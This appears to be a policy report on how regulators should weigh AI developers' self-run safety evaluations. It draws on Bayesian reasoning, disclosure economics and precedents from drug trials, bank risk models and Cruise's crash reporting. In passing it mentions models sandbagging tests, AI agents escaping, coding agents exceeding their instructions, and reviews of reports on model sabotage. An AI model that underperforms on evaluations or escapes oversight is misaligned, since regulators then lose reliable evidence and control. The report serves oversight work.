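A good score means less when the company that published it had several to choose from. A regulator can work out how much less with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds. If a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The regulator multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe:

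new odds = old odds × P(evidence if dangerous) / P(evidence if safe)

Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The developer names the test in advance, runs it once and files a clean result. A dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing and a safe one has a 90% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The odds that the model is dangerous therefore fall from 0.25 to about 0.056, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 5%.

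Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test clears 40 of the dangerous ones and 720 of the safe ones, so 40 of the 760 cleared models, or about 5%, are dangerous.

The 20% starting estimate is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. The same result would lower a starting estimate of 50% to 18%, and one of 5% to about 1%. But everyone should divide their odds by 4.5, so a regulator and a developer who disagree about how dangerous a model is may still agree on how much a test result should change their odds.

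They would first have to agree on the test's error rates, which are rarely known for tests of dangerous capabilities. If weak elicitation or sandbagging meant that the test caught only half of the dangerous models, a clean result would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to 12%, not 5%.

### One clean result out of several

Suppose the developer runs three independent versions of the test and files one clean result without mentioning the others. A dangerous model gets at least one clean result with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and a safe model does so with probability 99.9%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.49, and the probability that the model is dangerous falls only to about 11%.

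If a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, a clean result lowers that estimate only to 18% when the developer could try ten versions of the test and report one that the model passed. With unlimited versions, the estimate stays near 20%, because even a dangerous model will eventually pass one of them. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls news neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is, which describes a clean result from a developer with unlimited attempts.

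The filed result is true in all of these cases, but it is weaker evidence because the developer would probably have had a clean result to file even if the model were dangerous. Selective filing also hurts developers with safe models. If all three versions came out clean and the developer filed them all, the regulator's estimate of the chance of danger would fall to about 0.3%, compared with 11% if the developer filed only one.

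The 11% figure assumes that the versions are independent. If they always gave the same result, the developer would gain nothing from choosing among them, and the figure would be 5% again. For three similar tests, it is probably between 5% and 11%.

Selection doesn't always leave the regulator worse off. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) describes theoretical work on researchers who manipulate a trial, in which the effect on the evaluator depends on how much the evaluator gives up by accepting the researcher's claim. The same is true in this example. Suppose the regulator allows the release of any model with a clean filing. For every 1,000 models, a single test lets through 40 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 80 safe ones. If the developer can choose among three versions of the test, 98 dangerous models get through, but nearly all of those 80 safe models are cleared. A regulator who considers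 the two errors equally bad would prefer the three versions. The single test is better if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 1.4 times as bad as blocking a safe one, and the ratio is surely much higher for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Why an adverse filing counts for more

With one pre-specified test, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8. It raises the chance of danger from 20% to 67%.

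If the developer ran three versions of the evaluation and would have filed a clean result if it had got one, an adverse filing means that all three versions flagged the model. That happens to 51% of dangerous models and 0.1% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio is 512 and the chance that the model is dangerous is over 99%. The table compares the two kinds of filing, again assuming that the versions are independent.

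| Versions run | Chance of danger after one clean result is filed | Chance of danger after an adverse filing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67% |
| 2 | 8% | 94% |
| 3 | 11% | 99% |
| 10 | 18% | Over 99.9% |

The regulator usually doesn't know how many versions the developer ran. If it thinks one and three are equally likely, a clean filing lowers its estimate of the chance of danger to 8% and an adverse filing raises it to 76%. Both figures are higher than for a single test because the developer may have run three and filed the best result. A regulator that discounts a developer's good results because of possible selection should therefore also give extra weight to the bad ones.

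An adverse filing deserves the extra weight only if the developer was free to file something better. If the law required it to run one named test and report the result, the filing is worth only 67%. The extra weight also depends on the results being independent, because a faulty scoring rule that makes safe models look dangerous could flag all three versions, and three flags would then be little better than one.

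A developer may also have reasons to publish bad news. *Strategic Argumentation* notes that even biased experts volunteer some unfavourable information, and cites an advertisement for dBase IV software that described the product as more expensive than its competitors and worse at handling errors. A seller can admit a small fault to make its larger claims more believable. A developer could similarly report a minor weakness in a model's politeness while leaving out a worrying result on cyberattacks. Bad news deserves extra weight only when the developer would have preferred not to report it, as with a finding that delays a release or triggers costly safeguards.

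### When silence is bad news

So far the developer has not disclosed its other tests, and the regulator has allowed for this only by guessing how many there were. In 1981 two economists independently argued that a seller often can't benefit from staying silent.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as much or as little as it likes but may not lie. If it says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If it says "at least six", they should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". A seller who holds anything back gets the price of the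 worst box consistent with its statement, so it does best to state the exact number.

Milgrom reaches the same conclusion for a seller who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. In equilibrium, buyers assume that whatever is missing is bad, and the seller discloses everything relevant to the decision. Milgrom mentions a regulated firm facing a regulator as another case.

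In the running example, suppose the regulator knows that the developer ran three versions and can prove the result of each. A developer with three clean results files all three, and the chance of danger falls to 0.3%. A developer with two clean results files both, so that the regulator doesn't mistake it for one with a single clean result, and the chance of danger is 9%. A developer that files only one clean result must therefore have had two flags, which puts the chance of danger at 78%. The regulator should be far more worried than in the earlier case, where the same document meant an 11% chance of danger because the developer would have filed one clean result whatever else it had found.

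This argument needs several assumptions, which Grossman and Milgrom state openly:

- The seller's statements are true, or buyers can check them at no cost and punish a lie.
- The seller knows the quality of the product, and buyers know that it knows.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Buyers can tell when the seller is withholding something.

Grossman concluded that when these conditions hold, a law forcing sellers to disclose is unnecessary. He noted that the result fails when disclosure is costly, and he urged readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution". Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested modelling a buyer who doesn't know how much data the seller has, but did not pursue it.

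In one equilibrium of a model where the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the seller reports its most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if a developer ran 20 tests and put five in a summary, the regulator should assume that the other 15 went no better than the weakest of the five. To make this inference, the regulator must know how many tests the developer ran.

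### Can rivals supply what the regulator doesn't know?

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties, such as opposing lawyers in court, brings out information that one party alone would omit, when the information they provide is verifiable. The paper finds that a decision-maker may not need competing parties if it is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If it is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information, though it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

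A rival AI developer would like to expose a weak evaluation, but it seldom has access to the unreleased model or the test records. Advocacy groups may want the opposite outcome from the developer, but they have even less data. In a consultation on whether to make a rule, several developers may share an interest in leaving out the same evidence, so a regulator may learn little more from ten responses than from one. But developers sometimes disagree, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2023 when they gave the NTIA different advice on whether testing should be mandatory. When companies' interests conflict, a regulator can learn a good deal by asking each what is wrong with the other's tests.

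### When the applicant decides how much to test

Grossman and Milgrom start with a seller who already has the information, but an AI developer also decides how much information to produce. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study an applicant that pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The applicant and the regulator begin with the same beliefs, and both see every result as it arrives.

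An applicant that can apply only once stops its research as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the regulator to approve. In the running example, a regulator might think that releasing a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. It would then approve any model with less than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the developer's first result is clean, that chance is 5% and the developer applies at once. If the first result is a flag, the chance is 67% and the developer keeps testing. One clean result lowers it to 31% and a second to 9%, and the developer then applies. The regulator has seen all three results and 9% is the correct figure, so it isn't deceived. But the developer has no reason to run a fourth test, even though it might show that the model is dangerous.

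A regulator that can keep asking for more evidence sets a higher standard, because it doesn't pay for the research. That standard is harder to reach, so the applicant gives up sooner when early results are bad. Henry and Ottaviani show that both sides do better if the regulator commits to a standard before the research starts. The committed standard is stricter than the bare minimum but more lenient than the one the regulator would otherwise insist on.

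Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society can do better by letting the applicant decide when to stop research and apply. A regulator that doesn't bear the cost of research will demand too much of it, and good products will be abandoned or arrive late. This is a serious argument for light regulation, and a developer could fairly cite it in a consultation. But if research is free and delay does no harm, society does better when the regulator commits to a standard, which avoids both approving bad products and rejecting good ones. Many automated AI tests take only hours or days, which favours a committed standard, while a laboratory trial with human participants takes months, which favours leaving the decision to the applicant. The case for leniency also weakens if a model could harm many people who have no say in its approval, unless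 the regulator counts their losses in full.

In the model, the regulator sees all the results. According to Henry and Ottaviani, the outcome would be the same if the applicant saw them privately and could prove them, as long as the regulator could see how long the research had lasted. For an AI test, the regulator would similarly need to know how many versions and runs there were.

*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* examines what happens when the regulator can't see how much testing an applicant did. The applicant has to do more research than it otherwise would to prove that it is hiding nothing, and ends up strictly worse off. So an honest developer has a selfish reason to show the regulator how much testing it did. But the extra research may be good for society, and a law that made all results public could do harm by removing the need for it. The same analysis also identifies cases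 in which applicants withhold evidence, where the argument for compulsory disclosure is stronger.

### How well does the theory fit AI?

The assumption that fits worst is probably that a regulator can tell when something is missing. A buyer knows that a box of apples contains some number of apples, and will notice if the seller doesn't state it. But a regulator has no complete list of the tests a developer might have run. Grossman saw this problem in house sales, where there are so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask. He thought laws requiring sellers to disclose known defects were presumably meant to fix this. Similarly, an AI regulator can't treat silence about a test as bad news if it has never heard of the test.

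The developer may not know the answer either. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller reports good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has bad results or inconclusive ones, so they think better of a product with bad results than they should.

A regulator can learn much more from a developer's silence if it first finds out whether the developer ran the test. Suppose the developer has at most one test result and files it only if it is clean. If the regulator is certain that a result exists, silence means the test raised a flag, and the chance of danger is 67%. If the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a result exists, silence raises the chance of danger to only 52%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance, the figure is 29%.

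This gives developers some reason not to run a test at all, since a company that never looked can truthfully say it found nothing. BSA's warning to the NTIA that compulsory publication would make companies look less hard for problems rests on a similar incentive. A duty to run particular tests addresses this incentive better than a duty to publish whatever tests exist.

The theory is more realistic about outright lies. Developers file repeatedly with the same authorities, so one exposed fabrication would damage every later filing. EU fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information add to the risk. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists a reputation for honesty among the reasons to believe someone trying to change your mind, along with shared interests and verifiable claims. Developers share some interests with the public, since a disaster caused by their model would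 badly hurt them too. Most of the harm would fall on others, though, and a company racing a competitor may accept a risk that the public would refuse.

When buyers can't check a seller's claims, Grossman suggests, the seller can also make them believable by offering a full warranty. Such a warranty is cheap for the maker of a reliable car and expensive for the maker of a bad one. A developer could in principle promise to pay for any harm its model causes. A regulator could learn something from that promise about the risk of small, traceable harms, but little about the risk of a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

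Evidence can be useful even if it can be faked. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, argues that regulation can work through evidence that is easier or harder to produce depending on how the party has behaved. Detailed, dated records of every run might be an example. A developer that tested properly already has them, while one that did not would have to invent thousands of consistent entries and hope no employee objected.

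Reputation and fines do least to stop a developer from choosing the most favourable of several true results, because an outsider who reruns the filed version of the test will get the same answer. If the law also requires the developer to state how many versions it ran, leaving some out becomes a false statement that an investigator can check against the records. A regulator that trusts this count can treat a clean result from a single pre-specified test as lowering the chance of danger to 5%.

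## What happened when other regulators relied on tests run by the regulated company?

A regulator can more easily trust a company's count of its own tests if the company reports each one before it begins. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States, receives such notice. Bank supervisors and the regulators of medical devices and self-driving cars also depend on evidence from the companies they oversee, though on different terms. In medicine and banking, researchers have measured the bias in companies' accounts by comparing them with fuller records. AI developers' filings are too new for such a comparison.

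### Medicines: one set of trials, two sets of records

A company that wants to sell a new drug pays for the trials and usually plays a large part in running them. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without the company or a contract research firm in only one of these trials. A trial with university authors in a leading journal can therefore be very close to a company's test of its own product.

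The FDA limits what a company can do with this control. The agency receives the plan for each trial, called the protocol, before the trial starts. The protocol names a primary outcome, such as the change in patients' scores on a depression scale after eight weeks, and that outcome decides whether the trial succeeded. The company later files data on individual patients as well as averages, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis and see, for example, how much the result depends on patients who dropped out. FDA inspectors can also visit the trial clinics and compare their medical records with the data the company filed.

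Public registration helps everyone outside the FDA. The company enters a trial in an open database such as ClinicalTrials.gov before it starts, so doctors and researchers know the trial exists even if its results are never published. For many years they had no such help. *In the Literature* (2009), in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, points out that FDA reviewers could see all the data on a drug while the doctors who prescribed it could not. The FDA therefore had a complete record of trials that the journals reported only selectively. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), a team led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner compared the FDA's record with the journals'.

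The team examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that, in the team's opinion, conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as not positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

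The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they were. Their average advantage over a placebo, measured in standard deviations of patients' scores, was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of about 32%. For individual drugs the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. The team could not tell how much of the increase was due to companies that never submitted a paper and how much to editors who turned down disappointing results.

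*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the same 74. Ten of the negative trials appeared positive in journals because the papers left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one. Without the FDA's reviews, nobody could have worked out that these trials had failed by their own protocols.

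A system card is much like the journal record, since the company decides what goes in. The EU's Model Report is closer to an FDA file, because the AI Office can demand the records behind it. But the developer sends the report at about the time of release, when it already knows its test results, whereas the FDA has a trial's protocol before anyone knows the result.

### Did registration fix the problem?

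In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 US law then required public registration for many trials and set up a database of basic results. In a follow-up to the 2008 paper, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

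The FDA had judged half of these trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Of the 15 unfavourable trials, 7 (47%) were published in agreement with the FDA's conclusion, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six were never published. The other two were published only in a single pooled article, which handled dropouts differently from the primary analysis and reported a significant benefit. The journals exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older drugs. For the two newest drugs, they reported every trial accurately.

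The new rules probably helped, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and public criticism might have produced much of the improvement anyway. Enforcement of the 2007 law has been weak, with more than $5 billion in fines accrued and never collected. A legal duty to disclose can apparently do some good even when the penalties are rarely enforced, though companies that expect no fine have less reason to comply.

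One of the four drugs, vilazodone, shows what a regulator gains from the full list. Two of its trials were positive and five were negative, but only the positive ones appeared in journals. If the drug did nothing and each trial had a 2.5% chance of a false positive, two positive trials out of two would occur about 0.06% of the time, while at least two out of seven would occur about 1.2% of the time. Including the negative trials makes the evidence much weaker, although it still favours the drug.

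The FDA saw all seven trials and approved vilazodone in January 2011. That may have been reasonable, because the doses in the failed trials were not clearly within the range the FDA approved. (The argument is slightly circular, since the FDA sets the dose range partly by looking at which doses succeeded.) A regulator that sees all the evidence may still approve a product, but it knows about the failed tests when it decides.

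### Bias in well-run studies

Antidepressants are one class of drugs, and their effects are small enough that many trials fail. A much broader Cochrane review from 2017, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh also led, pools 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

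Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The evidence on harms was inconclusive because only four papers compared them, and the confidence interval for the ratio was wide (0.64 to 2.93).

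Cochrane found no difference in how well the two groups of studies randomised patients, followed them up or avoided selective reporting. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias came from something the standard checklist of flaws does not cover. For example, a company might run an otherwise sound trial that compares its drug with a weak rival, or with too low a dose of a good one.

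Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Trials are expensive, so companies tend to pay for them only when earlier results look promising, which may make their trials succeed more often. It is harder to excuse the fact that sponsored studies' written conclusions agreed with their results less often than other studies' did (a ratio of 0.83).

More recent trials show a similar pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials paid for entirely by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for all trials, because the paper covers only the most cited ones and doctors are more likely to cite a trial if the treatment worked.

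Given the Cochrane result, checking the technical quality of AI evaluations is probably not enough to police them. An official could examine a developer's harness, sample size and statistics, find nothing wrong, and still miss that the company had picked a test its model was likely to pass, so the choice of test needs a separate justification.

### AI medical devices

The FDA also regulates medical software that uses AI, such as a program that looks for signs of a stroke in a brain scan. The company tests its own product and submits the results. The test is often retrospective, meaning the company runs the program on stored scans for which doctors have already settled the diagnosis. This is quick and can cover thousands of patients, but it measures only how well the program reads the scans.

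A prospective study follows the program as doctors use it with new patients. It can show that doctors ignore a correct warning, that they trust a wrong one, or that a hospital's scanner produces images unlike those in the test. Hong and colleagues found a similar gap in biology between performance on written questions and performance in laboratory work.

Many medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This saves a lot of repeated testing, but it also makes the new device's clearance depend on how well someone tested the old one. Small losses can also add up. Suppose the detection rate of a stroke-detection program could fall by one percentage point with each new version and the program would still count as equivalent. A program that began by catching 95% of strokes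 could be catching 85% after ten new versions, even though every filing was accurate.

The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" exemption carries some of the same risk. But the earlier model must have had its own full assessment, so a developer can't build a long chain of comparisons in which only the first model had an outside evaluator. An authority should make sure that companies meet this condition, since a developer that releases several models a year could overlook it many times.

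A Cochrane review found no difference between drugs and devices in how strongly sponsorship was associated with favourable conclusions. But only four papers allowed the comparison, and the review's search ended in 2015, before most AI devices existed. The finding gives regulators reason to expect some bias in device makers' studies, but it doesn't show how large that bias is for software.

### How banks' own models lowered their capital

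Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier loans require more capital. Suppose a bank lends a company €1 million and the loan has a risk weight of 50%. The loan counts as €500,000 of risk-weighted assets, and if the requirement is 8%, the bank needs €40,000 of capital. If the bank can justify a risk weight of 25%, it needs only €20,000 and can use the other €20,000 to back more loans.

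Under the standardised approach, the regulation sets the risk weights. The international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, also let banks use internal models to estimate, among other things, each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year. The supervisor has to approve the models and receives their estimates. Arnal and Lannoo (2026) explain in *Do Not Blame Basel* that a sophisticated bank may be able to measure risk more precisely than a simple rule can, and that the arrangement gives banks a reason to build good risk systems. AI developers make much the same case for testing their own models.

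Germany introduced its rules gradually, which let researchers check the banks' honesty. Two banks might lend to the same firm in the same year, one under an approved model and the other still waiting for approval. Both estimated the probability that the firm would default, but only the first bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) found that the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when capital requirements depended on them. The researchers calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more, if the rules had used actual default rates.

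This doesn't look like an honest forecasting error, because the banks charged higher interest on the loans under internal models, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The understatement was also greater at banks short of capital and where the rules left the bank more discretion. The banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system. The problem was worse in loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. They accept that other explanations are possible, but under all of them the banks hold less capital than the regulator intended.

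American data support the same conclusion. In the US, several banks often share a large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 very large banks' estimates for the same loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. Estimates of the probability of default differed by up to one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

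Optimism at the weaker banks doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because it remained when the researchers allowed for each bank's fixed characteristics and was strongest for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know least. The weaker banks' estimates were not only lower on average but also explained less of the variation in the loans' interest rates, so they seem to have contained less information. Plosser and Santos note that supervisors had no specified penalty for a model that performed badly.

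International supervisors had found related problems by giving banks a common task. In a 2013 study, the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, asked 32 large banking groups to assess the same hypothetical loans. Arnal and Lannoo recount that 22 of the banks would have had capital ratios within one percentage point of a 10% benchmark, but the outliers could have been two points above or below it. An AI regulator could similarly ask several developers to evaluate the same openly available model, then look at whose tests found the least danger.

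### Inspect the models or limit their effect?

Supervisors first tried to improve the banks' models. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) carried out its largest supervisory project, a review of internal models at the banks it oversees. The review produced more than 5,000 findings and raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or about 12% for the models under review. Arnal and Lannoo report that material differences between banks remained afterward.

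The other response was to limit how much a bank could gain from its model. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) recalls that at the height of the financial crisis many people "lost faith" in the risk-weighted capital ratios banks reported. The reforms barred all internal models for shares and the most flexible ones for lending to large companies. They also introduced an output floor. According to BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*, the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with internal models can be no lower than 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approach.

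In the Basel Committee's example, a bank calculates risk-weighted assets of 76 with its own models and 140 with the standardised approach. The floor is 72.5% of 140, so the bank has to use 101.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs 8.12 of capital, compared with 6.08 without the floor and 11.2 if it could not use its models at all. The bank still benefits from measuring its risks well, and the supervisor can limit the damage from a wrong model without first proving that it is wrong.

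A comparable rule for AI would set default safeguards for every model of a certain kind and limit how far the developer's evaluations could relax them. That would greatly reduce the harm from a biased test. The obstacle is that AI lacks a standardised calculation like the one banking already had. The closest equivalent in the EU's AI Act is the amount of computation used in training, which is a crude guide to what a model can do.

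Regulated companies can also make submissions about the safeguards against their own figures. The EU is phasing in the floor, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030, but in 2026 the European Commission asked in a consultation whether to revise it. The European Banking Federation replied that the floor should apply only to whole banking groups and, with less emphasis, that the 72.5% should be lowered. The ECB's supervisory leaders warned against cutting capital requirements for the sake of competitiveness.

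American regulators proposed a different approach in March 2026. *US blows the floors off Basel III* describes them as abandoning floors they had fought hard to include in the international standard. However, the proposal would also remove internal models for most purposes other than market risk, so a floor would have little effect. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* cites an estimate that the largest banks' required capital would fall by up to 4.8%. The proposal would rely less on banks' own estimates and require less capital overall, but only the lower capital requirement is a concession to the industry.

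### Cruise's report of a crash

Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States test the cars themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, orders them to report certain crashes, sometimes within a day. Much of what the agency knows about a crash therefore comes from the company whose car was involved.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise filed its one-day report on 3 October. According to its later consent order with NHTSA, Cruise had given the agency a video earlier that day that included what happened after the impact. But Cruise left the dragging out of the report's written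 description.

A human driver might also have hit a pedestrian who was thrown in front of the car, but moving off with her underneath was a failure of the automated system. The omission mattered because this was the most important fact in the case for anyone deciding whether the cars were safe. In its announcement of the order, NHTSA said that two of Cruise's reports had left it out and that several of the company's crash reports were incomplete.

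California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence, the company suspended driverless operations across the country, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Fortune (2024) reported. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and submit a plan for improving its reporting. It also had to file regular reports on its operations and meet NHTSA officials every quarter, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

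A criminal case followed in November. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had admitted providing a false record intended to influence a federal investigation. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise was fined $500,000 and that prosecutors deferred the case under a three-year agreement. The two payments came to $2 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its licence must have cost Cruise far more.

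Two features of the case bear on AI filings. First, the agency had both the raw evidence and a misleading summary. The video made the omission easy to prove, but an official who relied on the written report would not have known about the dragging. An authority that asks for transcripts of an AI evaluation needs staff with time to read them. Second, the crash took place on a public street, with an injured person and other witnesses, so Cruise could not have kept it secret for long. A worrying evaluation result usually exists only on the developer's computers. The European Commission learned of the AI agents' escapes partly through the press, even though those escapes had outside victims.

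### When has sponsor-run testing worked?

The cases differ in how much a regulator can check and in what a company could lose. The table lists the main conditions, with frontier AI for comparison.

| Field | Agreed outcome | Stable product | Inspection | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Primary outcome, fixed before the trial | Yes, the same drug in trial and pharmacy | Protocols, patient-level data, site visits | Refusal of approval, lawsuits, fines that regulators seldom collect |
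| Bank models | Default within a year, known afterwards | Partly, since the loans change but records remain | Approval and review of each model | More capital; no set penalty for poor models in the American study |
| AI medical devices | Usually a confirmed diagnosis | Partly, since software can change | FDA review of the filing | Refusal of clearance |
| Self-driving cars | Crashes and injuries | Partly, because of software updates | Crash reports and investigations | Loss of licence, recall, fines, prosecution |
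| Frontier AI | None for most severe harms | No, as models, safeguards and tools change often | Full access possible in the EU, mostly disclosure in US states | Fines for false filings, and in the EU restriction or withdrawal |

Having an agreed outcome probably matters most. Researchers could catch the German banks because borrowers later defaulted or didn't, and there was no dispute about what counted as a default. A forecast that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon can't be tested this way, but some of a developer's other claims can. If a company files an estimate of how often its coding agent will exceed its instructions, a regulator can compare that estimate six months later with what the company's monitoring found. Developers that were repeatedly too optimistic about common, minor failures would deserve less trust about rare, severe ones.

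Even good testing is weaker evidence in a filing if the product changes afterward. A drug sold in pharmacies is chemically the same as the one tested in the trial, but a language model may get new safeguards, tools or a different harness soon after release, so a regulator needs to know which changes require a new test. Software updates create the same problem for self-driving cars, though the company and the regulator can at least count crashes before and after an update.

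Inspection has worked better in some fields than in others. Because the FDA knows about trials in advance, companies can't hide failures. The ECB's inspectors corrected a great deal in banks' models, but large differences between the models remained, probably because a single bank can have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. AI evaluations seem closer to the bank models, since they have many adjustable settings and few people outside the company understand them. The practice in bank supervision of keeping examiners inside a company is also a precedent for embedded evaluators.

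Companies can still test their own products honestly. About half of the antidepressant trials that companies ran and filed with the FDA failed, including five trials of vilazodone, so companies could not always get the results they wanted. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* is critical of the evidence for these drugs, but it still rates the FDA's data above the journals' because the agency knows of every registered trial and its review leaves less room to manipulate the analysis. Companies ran the trials behind both sets of data, but they could leave out more when they published in journals.

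The German banks are an even clearer example, because the same banks produced good and bad estimates at the same time. Behn and colleagues did not find the same downward bias for loans still under the standardised approach, where the estimates had no effect on capital. The banks knew how to measure risk, and they did it better when they had nothing to gain from a low estimate.

AI developers also run evaluations for their own use, for example to decide how tightly to guard a model's weights or whether staff may run the model with access to internal systems. A company that misjudges those questions suffers much of the harm itself. A regulator could ask for these internal assessments and compare them with what the developer filed. It would have to use them carefully, because employees who know that an unfavorable assessment can delay a release have a reason to write a more favorable one.

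## Do outside evaluators supply better evidence?

An outside evaluator usually has less to gain from a favourable result than the company that built the model, but knows less about the model. How much this matters depends on the evaluator's job. Some outsiders review the developer's written argument, others test the model themselves, and a few have begun to audit how the company works. A filing that mentions only "external evaluation" could mean any of these.

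### Reviewing the developer's argument

A reviewer reads the developer's report and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. It lists reviews from October 2025 and March 2026 of Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a broader risk report from February, in which Anthropic set out its argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development.

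According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and a version of the report with five passages that are missing from the public one. METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions depend on non-public material, so readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

An outside review of a developer's report is good at finding weak inferences and overlooked risks. It is worse at finding facts the developer left out, because the developer supplies the material. If a company ran three versions of a test and wrote up only one, the reviewer might find nothing wrong unless they asked how many versions there were.

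METR published a review, then updated it in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's public report. It promised another update if the final changes materially affected its opinions. Revising a report after criticism is sensible and gives the regulator a better argument. But the regulator should also see the earlier draft, because it shows which claims the developer could not defend. Anyone citing a review in a submission should say which version of the report it covers.

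### Testing the model

An evaluator that wants to rerun a developer's test, or add its own, needs access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three kinds. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access is complete, and lets the evaluator study the model's internal activity and train the model further.

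Deeper access can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities could calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. This works only if the evaluator already knows the answer's wording, so it doesn't replace ordinary testing.

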